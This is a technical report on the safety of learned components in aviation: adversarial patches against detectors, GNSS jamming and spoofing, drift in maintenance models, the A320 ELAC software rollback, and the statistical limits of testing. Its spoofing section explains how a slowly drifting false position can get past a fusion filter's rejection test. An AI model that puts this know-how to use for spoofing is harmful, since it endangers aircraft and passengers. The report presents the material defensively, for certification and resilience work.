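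Dim morning light explained some of the failures, and a crossing runway that hid the markings explained others. But TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, when its pictures were bright and sharp. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. At 2 p.m. the system performed better under dark cloud than under a clear sky, so a check that rejected only dim or blurred pictures would have missed this problem.

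The researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the errors came from the network and not the steering controller. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 per cent. Another version, trained on a more even spread of conditions, succeeded in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in only 0.6 per cent, but the crossing runway remained a problem. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) gives the final results after further retraining as 86 per cent of runs succeeding and 0.5 per cent leaving the runway. About one run in seven still missed the requirement, even though the retraining images came from the same simulator as the test runs.

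### Patterns designed to mislead a model

An adversarial pattern is a change to the input calculated to make a model fail. Training reduces a model's error by adjusting its weights, and an attacker can increase that error by adjusting the pixels of an image instead. The attacker knows the weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Some patterns are too faint for a person to notice. Dario and colleagues count these among errors on familiar data, because the altered image may still resemble the training images.

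The simplest experiments alter stored images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) digitally placed small patches on parked aircraft in overhead photographs, and the patches hid whole aircraft from a detector. Patches of random noise of similar size had much less effect, so covering part of the aircraft does not fully explain the result. The paper left tests of real patches to future work.

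Physical tests are harder for the attacker because distance, angle and light alter the pattern before it reaches the camera. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that attacks on overhead detection reduced average precision by up to 87.86 per cent in white-box tests and 85.48 per cent in black-box tests. Patches also deceived detectors in its reduced-scale physical experiments. For small drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) cites success rates above 80 per cent for printed patches designed to work at varying heights, angles and light levels, but finds no standard benchmark for such attacks.

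Attacks on navigation are closer to the landing problem. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a white-box method that optimises both a patch and its position to steer a small multirotor's neural network towards an output the attacker has chosen. It cites Nemcovsky and colleagues, who tested a patch against a visual navigation system in simulation and in the real world.

None of these works reports a test of a pattern painted or projected on a full-size runway and filmed by an aircraft on approach. This gap matters because *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) names adversarial attacks as one of three main challenges for runway detectors. The overhead results may not carry over to landing, because an approaching aircraft views the runway at a very shallow angle. With the camera from the earlier landing example and a 3-degree approach,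 a 10-metre square painted at the start of the runway would be about 3 pixels wide and less than a fifth of a pixel tall from 3 kilometres away. At 280 metres it would be about 32 pixels wide and less than 2 tall. An attacker would have to stretch the pattern along the runway or put it on an upright surface, which makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

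Airliners already receive falsified data through satellite navigation. Signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, defines jamming as intentional interference that prevents receivers from locking onto satellites. Jamming therefore causes missing data, while spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make receivers calculate a plausible but false position or time.

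Two series of figures show how interference has grown. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects data recorded aboard aircraft, and its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts how often aircraft lost their GPS signal. bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026) reports the cases registered by Latvia's air navigation service.

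| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights, IATA | Interference cases in Latvia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

IATA's rate levelled off in 2025, but it measures only lost signals, and a spoofed receiver may still give a position. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. Airline reports suggest that spoofing has grown faster than jamming. IATA (2026) found that jamming reports rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while spoofing reports rose by 193 per cent.

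However, reports miss most events. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives 0.77 reported cases per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, but the recorded rate of signal loss in that period was at least fifty times higher. Reports may also become a less useful measure of jamming in Europe, because EASA now passes on advice that airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety.

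Latvia registered 379 cases of interference from January to April 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate by Benoit Figuet, who runs a tracking site, that interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide. That would be just under 1 per cent of flights, based on the 2025 average of roughly 106,000 a day, though the share is much higher near conflict zones.

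### False positions, clocks and terrain warnings

Modern aircraft use satellite signals for much more than the map display. The effects Boeing (2026) has observed include wrong guidance on the head-up display, shifts in time and date, faulty weather displays and the loss of some automatic approach capability. The affected systems are conventional, and most of them work as designed but receive a false position or time.

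A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground. If a false signal makes a cruising aircraft appear to be beside a mountain, the system may issue a pull-up alert. EASA reports that such alerts have led some crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. A pull-up alert also takes priority over warnings about other aircraft, which makes an unexpected climb in busy airspace more dangerous. IATA also lists missing terrain warnings among the potential consequences.

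According to EASA, false time can make clocks wrong, affect fuel calculations and cause text messages between pilots and controllers to be discarded. Some effects last after the aircraft has left the area of interference, and a misleading position may appear only during the approach. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

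Frequent false warnings also weaken the crew's response to real ones. Hunt reports that some pilots switch off terrain alerts, and quotes the president of an international pilots' federation, who fears that pilots may lose trust in critical safety systems. A warning system based on a learned component would have the same problem if it used the same false position.

Most encounters with GPS disruption still end safely. In November 2026, about 50 aircraft lost GPS over the Netherlands for roughly 20 minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported the problem and landed using other systems. FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference* describes the fatal crash of a King Air C90 approaching Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The investigators'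 preliminary report does not establish how far the jamming contributed.

### Instructions to crews

Pilots have no cockpit alert to show whether they are being jammed or spoofed. Jamming is usually obvious at once, because systems lose their signal. EASA recommends, but does not require, that crews look for spoofing by comparing the aircraft's position with ground-based radio beacons, checking satellite time against another clock and watching the navigation system's estimate of its own uncertainty.

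EASA advises airlines to prepare before the flight by making sure that backup navigation equipment works, planning procedures that do not need satellites where possible, and allowing fuel for longer approaches. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, from an industry working group, suggests that crews start preparing in the air about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before an area of expected spoofing. Crews should go over their response to a terrain alert in cruise and watch for jamming, which often precedes spoofing and makes the receiver more vulnerable to a false signal.

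During GNSS interference, IATA advises crews to confirm their position with air traffic control before they try to fix the equipment. They can then navigate by ground beacons, inertial sensors or headings from a radar controller. In *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, Ryan reports that the FAA gives similar advice and recommends ground-based approaches even after the aircraft has left the area, because the effects of spoofing can persist.

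These procedures depend on ground equipment that still works and on pilots having time to compare sources. The FAA guide's list of effects on crews, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), includes heavier workload, fatigue and slower or inaccurate responses to alerts.

### How combining sensors helps, and how it spreads an error

Sensor fusion combines several measurements into one estimate. If two sensors each have a typical error of 5 metres and their errors are independent, the average of their readings has a typical error of about 3.5 metres. Fusion also covers gaps in one sensor's data. An inertial system tracks position by adding up the aircraft's accelerations and rotations, so it still works when a jammer blocks satellite signals. Its small errors accumulate, and satellite readings normally correct them.

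That correction also means a false satellite signal can corrupt the position estimate. EASA lists deviations in the combined inertial and satellite position among the symptoms of spoofing. Suppose a simple filter predicts the aircraft's position from inertial data every second, then moves the estimate 10 per cent of the way towards the satellite reading. To guard against false data, it rejects any reading more than 50 metres from its prediction.

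A sudden jump of 1,800 metres fails this test. But suppose the spoofed position drifts away from the true one by 3 metres every second. The filter follows the drift, and the gap between prediction and reading settles at 30 metres, where the 10 per cent correction equals the 3-metre drift. The test never rejects a reading, and after ten minutes the combined position is wrong by about 1,770 metres. If the true signal then returns, it differs from the prediction by about that distance, so the filter rejects it.

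Real navigation systems use more elaborate tests, but they still need at least one source that the false signal has not influenced, such as an inertial estimate that never receives satellite corrections or a distance measured from a ground beacon. If only two sources are available and they disagree, the system can detect an error but cannot identify which source is wrong. Small drones that rely on a single camera have no second source for comparison.

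A camera-based landing system could serve as the independent source, but it may itself rely on a sensor that can be spoofed. Dario and colleagues suggest using a GPS-like sensor to check that the aircraft is within the detector's approach limits. Spoofing could make that check accept images taken outside the limits, or reject good images when the aircraft most needs the camera.

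## Data drift and other changes after entry into service

Data drift is a change over time in the operating data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, aircraft lost their GPS signal almost twice as often in 2025 as in 2022, so a model trained on flight data from 2022, with its weights then frozen, would have encountered such losses more and more often. An unfamiliar image may mislead a runway detector on one approach, but drift affects everyday data, so it can cause errors for months.

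Developers also change components after entry into service, when they correct faults, add functions or retrain models. These changes can introduce new errors. In November 2025, airlines had to remove an update to conventional flight-control software from thousands of Airbus A320 aircraft.

### How an engine model goes out of date

Predictive maintenance uses recorded data to estimate when a part will need repair or replacement. Suppose an airline uses a machine-learning model to estimate how many more flights an engine can make before it needs a workshop visit. After each take-off, the model receives the outside air temperature and the engine's exhaust temperature, fuel flow and vibration. A worn engine runs hotter, so the model has learned to treat a rising exhaust temperature as a sign of wear.

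An airline might train a model on data from cool northern airports and then open routes from desert cities. This causes input drift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given set of readings stays the same. The model may become less accurate because its training data included few take-offs in hot weather.

In the other main type of drift, often called concept drift, the correct answer for the same readings changes. Suppose mechanics fit a new temperature sensor that reads 10 degrees higher than the old one. If wear normally adds one degree every 50 flights, the engine appears to have suddenly aged by 500 flights. A repair can cause the opposite error. If a workshop restores the turbine but leaves an old bearing in place, the exhaust temperature falls to a level that only young engines had in the training data. The model then predicts a long life, although the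 bearing may fail soon.

The type of drift also depends on the model's inputs. If the model did not receive the outside air temperature, the desert routes would also cause concept drift, because the same exhaust temperature could come from a worn engine in cool air or a healthy engine in hot air.

### Early removals and feedback

Feedback occurs when people act on a prediction and so change the data that the model, or its next version, receives. Predictive maintenance is especially prone to this because an airline that trusts a warning removes the part before anyone can see whether it would have failed.

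Suppose an airline has 1,000 fuel pumps, of which 40 would fail during the next year. The model flags 60 pumps, including 30 of those 40. The airline replaces all 60, and the 10 pumps the model missed fail in service. The records show 60 early removals and 10 failures, but not which 30 warnings were correct.

If analysts count every removal as a prevented failure, the model appears to have been right 60 times out of 60. A new version trained on those records would learn to repeat the old version's warnings, including the false ones. If the analysts count only failures in service, all 60 warnings look false. The new version might then learn to treat the readings that precede a failure as harmless, because no pump with those readings stayed in service long enough to fail.

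A better record would list a pump removed after 800 flights as having lasted at least 800. Statistical methods can use such incomplete lifetimes, but only if some pumps with similar readings stayed in service. Mechanics can also take removed pumps apart and look for damage, though they may have to guess how much longer a worn pump would have lasted. For parts with no effect on safety, such as seat-back screens, the airline could leave a random sample of flagged parts in place and see how many fail. It could not responsibly do this with a part whose failure might endanger the aircraft.

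### The population stability index

Engineers can look for input drift before they know whether the predictions were right. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the old and new shares of readings in fixed bands. For each band, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of these products over all the bands.

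| Exhaust temperature | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.10. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a value below 0.10 as a small change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a warning, and a higher value as a large change. These thresholds have no fixed relation to a model's accuracy or to safety. Chance can also produce a warning if the sample is small. With three bands and only 20 recent readings to compare with a large training set, the index would average about 0.10 even if nothing had changed.

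The index also does not detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the shares remain at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the index is zero. Of 1,000 engines, 200 are in the high band, and in the training data 10 per cent of such engines needed removal within 100 flights. The airline then starts using a new type of seal that wears out faster without affecting the exhaust temperature, and the true rate rises to 30 per cent. The model still predicts 20 removals from the high band, but 60 engines need one. The airline can discover the error only by comparing predictions with outcomes. This takes up to 100 flights and works poorly if engines are removed early, because the airline cannot then see whether they would have needed removal.

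### Evidence from aviation data

The GPS figures show operating data changing across many airlines. If each GPS loss in IATA's counts affected a different flight, the share of flights with a loss rose from 3.09 per cent in 2022 to 5.71 per cent in 2025. The population stability index for that change is only about 0.017, far below the usual warning threshold, because the condition is still rare. A monitoring team that relied on the index could therefore overlook a near doubling of a condition that matters for safety. The figures do not show how much accuracy any model lost. The earlier tests of runway detectors at night and on unfamiliar image sources show how much accuracy a detector can lose, but not how quickly.

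For engines, researchers often use NASA's C-MAPSS data, which simulate jet engines running until they fail. Some parts of the dataset have one operating condition and others have six, so researchers can train a model on one part and test it on another to imitate new routes. But the simulated engines are never repaired or removed early, so the data cannot show the effect of feedback from maintenance. None of this evidence follows a single model through years of airline service, and an airline would need that to decide how often to retrain.

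### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model always produces the same output from the same readings. This lets investigators reproduce an error by loading the weights that were in use. However, the model cannot adapt, so its accuracy may decline until developers retrain it.

A model that learns in service could adjust to desert routes by itself, but also to a developing fault. Suppose wear makes an engine's exhaust 0.1 degrees hotter on every flight, and the monitoring system sends an alert when a reading is more than 10 degrees above a baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alert comes after about 100 flights. If the system instead moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards each new reading, the gap between reading and baseline settles at one degree. After 300 flights the exhaust is 30 degrees hotter, and the system has sent no alert.

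Learning in service also makes testing harder. If each of 100 aircraft learns from its own flights, the airline soon has 100 different models, and testing one provides little evidence about the others.

### Retraining as a design change

Retraining changes a component's weights, so engineers have to treat it as a design change even if the code stays the same. The new version needs its own evidence of safety, and its own part number so that mechanics and investigators can tell which weights an aircraft carries.

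Part of that evidence comes from regression testing, which repeats earlier tests on the new version to find anything that used to work and no longer does. An average score can hide such losses. Suppose the old version answered 9,900 of 10,000 test cases correctly and the new one answers 9,930 correctly. The new version may have corrected 80 errors and introduced 50. If all 50 involve the same type of engine, airlines that fly that engine may be worse off after the update.

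When developers retrain a model because of drift, the old tests are not enough by themselves, because they contain few examples of the new conditions. Developers also need to test the model on recent data that they kept out of the training set, with outcomes that early removals have not distorted.

### Incident reports and airworthiness directives

Continuing airworthiness is the work of keeping an aircraft design safe after it has entered service. Airlines report failures to the manufacturer and the regulator. The manufacturer investigates and may issue instructions for an inspection, a repair or a software change. If the regulator decides that other aircraft of the same design may be unsafe, it can make the instructions compulsory with an airworthiness directive. An airline may then operate an affected aircraft only as the directive allows.

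Warnings about a fault found in service can be slow to reach operators. The Brussels Times' *Boeing experiences software issues with 737 Max planes* describes a fault in conventional software that can force the autopilot into a simpler mode after an aborted landing. It cites the Wall Street Journal's report that a software update had triggered the problem and that a customer alerted Boeing in November 2024. Boeing informed all 737 operators 21 months later, in August 2026.

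Drift may be harder to report than a fault like this. A mechanic who finds a worn part that the model had classified as healthy may replace it without reporting the wrong prediction, because nothing in the aircraft has behaved abnormally. An airline would have to routinely compare the model's predictions with workshop findings to notice a pattern.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

The system worked much faster after an incident on 30 October 2025. An Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. The movement lasted 4 to 5 seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, the autopilot stayed on and corrected the path,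 and the crew diverted to Tampa.

Injury counts range from none to 22. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) wrongly reported that nobody was injured. *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (AirlineGeeks, 2025) reported that 15 people went to hospital. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave 10 injuries in an early notice and 22 in its preliminary report of January 2026. The preliminary report, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants among the 124 people on board. The figure of 15 may be compatible with this, because medical staff also checked people at the airport.

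JetBlue's report to the FAA identified the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) as the cause. These computers run conventional software and send commands to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. After mechanics replaced the suspect computer, the system passed its test and the aircraft returned to service.

### The L104 software and the rollback

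The computers were running software version L104, which Airbus had introduced to improve safety. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed it as new in February 2024, and it supported the first step of the Safety Beyond Standard programme. One feature of that programme, described in Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), limits how far the nose can rise after the aircraft has lost its normal flight protections, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* also describes L104 as a protection against loss of control.

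On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to replace the L104 software before the next flight (*Removal of ELAC B L104*, 2025). Its investigation had found that the ELAC B computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the ELAC B did not have the problem, and neither did any software on the newer ELAC E.

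The remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+. On many aircraft, mechanics could load it into the existing computers, checking the part number before and after. On others they had to replace both computers. Airbus estimated three hours of work and asked each airline to report completion within a week.

EASA and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. EASA allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA skipped public consultation because of the possible structural damage, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). It estimated that the directive covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work.

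The recall affected about 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation worldwide. The National (2025) cited industry sources who expected a fairly short grounding for about two thirds of them. Kammel and Philip's sources estimated that about 1,000 needed new hardware. Daleo reported in *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by 1 December.

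### The suspected bit flip

Computers store numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A high-energy particle can strike a memory cell and change the bit stored there, which engineers call a bit flip or single event upset. The effect depends on which bit changes. If a computer stores the number 100 in eight bits, flipping the lowest bit makes it 101, while flipping the highest makes it 228.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences against bit flips. Several computers can perform the same calculation and outvote one that gives a different answer. Error-correcting memory repairs many bit flips, but not those inside the processor. Software can also keep several copies of critical data. The A380's landing-gear system, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect and restore a corrupted one.

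These defences explain how a software update could make the same hardware more vulnerable. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked and that had too little protection of its own. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that L104 might act on a stored condition that a bit flip can corrupt. He also considers whether L104 came with more vulnerable hardware, but this is less likely because Airbus' instructions for many aircraft only required mechanics to load the older software into the same computers.

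The evidence for a bit flip is indirect. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, reports in *Single Event Upset* that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but radiation. These tests could not rule out causes that Airbus had not considered. Airbus has not published a recording of a flipped bit, and Daniels noted in May 2026 that the company had released no further information.

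### The dispute about solar radiation

Airbus announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Bursts of fast protons can follow solar flares, and they create showers of other particles when they reach the atmosphere. But SIDC found no such burst in progress on 30 October. The aviation newsletter Visual Approach (2025) examined US government measurements and found unusually quiet conditions that day and in the week before. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reported that researchers at the University of Surrey called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling".

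SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so one could have caused the flip even when the Sun was quiet. This explanation would fit both the solar measurements and Airbus' finding that radiation can disturb L104, but nobody has shown that a particular cosmic ray hit the aircraft.

A real solar storm followed on 11 and 12 November, before the rollback. SIDC reports that radiation at airliner altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level, enough to cause around 60 memory errors per hour in each gigabyte. Visual Approach knew of no similar pitch-down during the storm. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against a solar effect, because a memory error may cause trouble only if it changes one critical value at the wrong moment.

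*Struck by a cosmic ray* explains why removing L104 made sense whatever caused the October incident. Solar flares can release dozens of times more particles than ordinary cosmic-ray showers, and in extreme cases thousands of times more, so a computer that one cosmic ray could upset would be at greater risk in a solar storm.

### What investigators had established by late 2026

The NTSB's preliminary text reports that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. It does not mention solar radiation or a bit flip. The investigation was still open in late August 2026. Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) reports that Thales, which makes the ELACs, said that its computer met Airbus' specifications and that the software behind the function in question was not the company's responsibility.

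The BEA's notice adds that the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. This is consistent with the bit-flip theory, since a corrupted value could have caused the switch or affected what happened during it, but the way the computers hand over control may also need correction. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switches. No court or investigator has confirmed this allegation.

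EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. L104 remains banned on the affected aircraft, but airlines may now install later approved versions as well as L103+. Airlines also had to amend their flight manuals.

### Rollback and bit flips in learned components

The A320 case shows that an update intended to improve safety can create a new hazard, although it did not involve data drift or a model that learned the wrong thing. Retraining a model could also introduce a new hazard. A quick rollback was possible because a well-tested earlier version existed and the affected aircraft could be identified by part number.

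Returning to an earlier version is less useful against drift. Suppose the airline retrains its engine model because desert routes have made the old one inaccurate, and the new version then has a serious error. Reinstalling the old weights would remove that error but bring back the out-of-date predictions. The airline would need another method in the meantime, such as inspecting the engines at fixed intervals.

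Bit flips can also directly change a learned component's weights. In the common 32-bit format, one flip can change a weight of 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth or turn it into a number with 39 digits. A changed weight affects every later prediction until the computer restores the correct value.

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) estimates how quickly such damage would build up in low Earth orbit, where satellites fly. For one network, accumulated bit flips would raise the error by 5 per cent after 1.7 years, or after 6.0 years with the paper's protective method. However, the protected network's error is 11.8 per cent higher than the unprotected network's from the start.

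A frozen model also allows a simpler defence against corruption. Its weights should never change in service, so a computer can regularly compare their checksum (a short number calculated from all the weights) with a stored value and reload a clean copy if the two differ. This check could not distinguish learning from corruption in a model that changes its weights as it learns in flight.

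## What testing and development evidence can show

Before a component enters service, developers can prevent many of the errors described so far by collecting better data, testing the trained model on new inputs and sometimes proving mathematically that it will behave as required. This work is the first layer of defence. EASA calls it learning assurance, which means planned evidence that data, training and testing produce a component that performs its function within its ODD. The evidence can be convincing when a failure would have minor or major effects. For catastrophic failure conditions, testing alone would take thousands of years to provide enough evidence, and proofs cover only the properties that engineers can write down.

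### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side, testing the code, the system and finally the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which turns the drawing into a W. For the runway detector, the work would run as follows:

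1. Engineers define the ODD and the requirements. For instance, the detector must work on daytime approaches to asphalt and concrete runways and place each corner within two pixels.
2. They turn the ODD into data requirements, such as a minimum number of images of each runway type and a limit on labelling errors.
3. The developer trains the model and records the data, settings and software behind each version.
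4. The developer tests the trained model on images kept out of training.
5. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model, then the whole landing system.

Data requirements could have prevented the earlier error on a pale concrete runway, because a reviewer could have used them to check whether the dataset had enough runways of that type.

Tests of the trained model have to replace some of the usual software evidence. Code coverage is little help because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree. A single photograph can therefore give 100 per cent coverage but almost no evidence of the model's accuracy.

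Aircraft computers have less memory and processing power than the machines used for training, and converting a trained model to run on them can introduce new errors. For example, engineers might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow only 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. Thousands of these changes combined could shift the model's estimate of a runway corner's position by a pixel or more.

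EASA expects developers to show that conversion has not degraded the model. The original and converted models could disagree on a few images and still have similar average scores, so it is safer to compare their outputs image by image. If the developer later moves the model to a different computer, engineers have to work out which evidence still applies.

### Complete and representative data

A dataset is complete if it covers every relevant condition in the ODD. It is representative if those conditions occur in it about as often as they do in operation.

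Completeness is harder to achieve as the number of conditions grows. An ODD with four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, six runway types and four ranges of distance has 480 combinations. Ten conditions with five values each have almost ten million, which is too many to photograph. Engineers may also overlook a condition, such as the aircraft's own shadow, which disturbed TaxiNet on sunny afternoons.

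A representative dataset has few examples of rare conditions. Suppose one approach in a thousand is to a runway partly covered by blown sand. A representative test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten images of such runways. Even if the detector is right on all ten, its true error rate on sandy runways could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 26 per cent. Developers can collect extra images of sandy runways and weight the results by how often such runways occur, but they need to know that frequency.

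EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical ways of assessing these properties. The project's summary report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. The researchers tried existing methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions.

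None of the methods could separate the effects of these factors. Some gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but experts still had to interpret the results, and the attempt on speech data did not help. A developer therefore cannot give a regulator one reliable completeness score. The project recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases. The model's behaviour can reveal a weakness only if the developer has test data that exposes it.

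The project's performance targets also allowed far more errors than aircraft safety requirements do. The target for speech recognition was a word error rate of 10 per cent. If errors were independent, a ten-word instruction would have a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one. Such a transcript might help a pilot who also hears the controller, but it would be a poor basis for automatic action.

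### Generalisation to new inputs

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. The landing model that Valentin and colleagues tested in 2026 made much larger corner errors on test images than on training images. A large gap like this suggests overfitting, where training has fitted the model to details peculiar to its examples.

In one of its objectives, EASA asks developers for a quantified generalisation bound, a mathematical guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the error rate on new inputs is no higher than the measured rate plus a margin. If the developer fixes the model before testing it on n independent images, a standard formula gives a margin of √(3/(2n)) at 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

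A bound calculated from training images is much weaker, because training selected the model from a huge number of possible models. With M possible models, the margin grows to about √((ln M + 3)/2n). A million 32-bit weights allow 2^32,000,000 possible models, so ln M is about 22 million. For 10,000 images the margin is then about 3,300 per cent, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

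Researchers have found tighter bounds, but Galibert and colleagues warn that developers often misunderstand them. Some measures based on the size of a model's weights give better ratings to models that generalise worse. In practice, developers combine theory with extensive testing, and both depend on test data that resemble operating conditions.

### Robustness to changed inputs

Robustness means that a model's output stays acceptable when its input is noisy, altered or unusual. Galibert and colleagues explain that EASA uses the term broadly, to include rare conditions, out-of-distribution inputs and patterns designed to mislead a model. They also distinguish changes to pixels from changes to objects or whole scenes. A detector that tolerates camera noise may still fail when a lorry hides one corner of the runway, so developers need separate tests for each kind of change.

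A common approach is to test a model at the limits of its ODD. If ten quantities, such as distance and sun angle, each have a lower and an upper limit, a test team could simulate all 1,024 combinations of those limits. But a model can also fail far from any limit, in conditions that seem easy, as TaxiNet did on clear afternoons.

### How many hours of testing a failure rate requires

If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n failure-free hours, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

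| Failure condition | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | About 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the longest test would grow from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then corrects the component, the old version's test record no longer applies directly to the new one.

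Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because such tests would take too long. They also found that reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers correct faults, do not solve the problem. If the gaps start at 100 hours and double after each correction, it takes more than 23 doublings to reach a billion hours, and by then the test has already lasted more than a billion hours.

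Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They argued that an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident about a billion hours, the observer would need a test of comparable length or very strong evidence from elsewhere. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the scientifically justified levels of reliability as relatively modest.

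Simulation makes test hours easier to accumulate. If 10,000 simulators each run a hundred times faster than real time, they produce 3 billion hours in about four months. But the resulting bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs once in 10 million flight hours and always makes the component fail, the component could pass the whole test even though its true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the ceiling for catastrophic failures.

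Independent tests of a learned component can also be difficult to count. Suppose a detector made no errors on 2,212 images of 79 runways, the size of the test set that Dario and colleagues used. If every image counted as an independent test, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.14 per cent. But if the detector tends to get all the images of a runway right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only 79 tests, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

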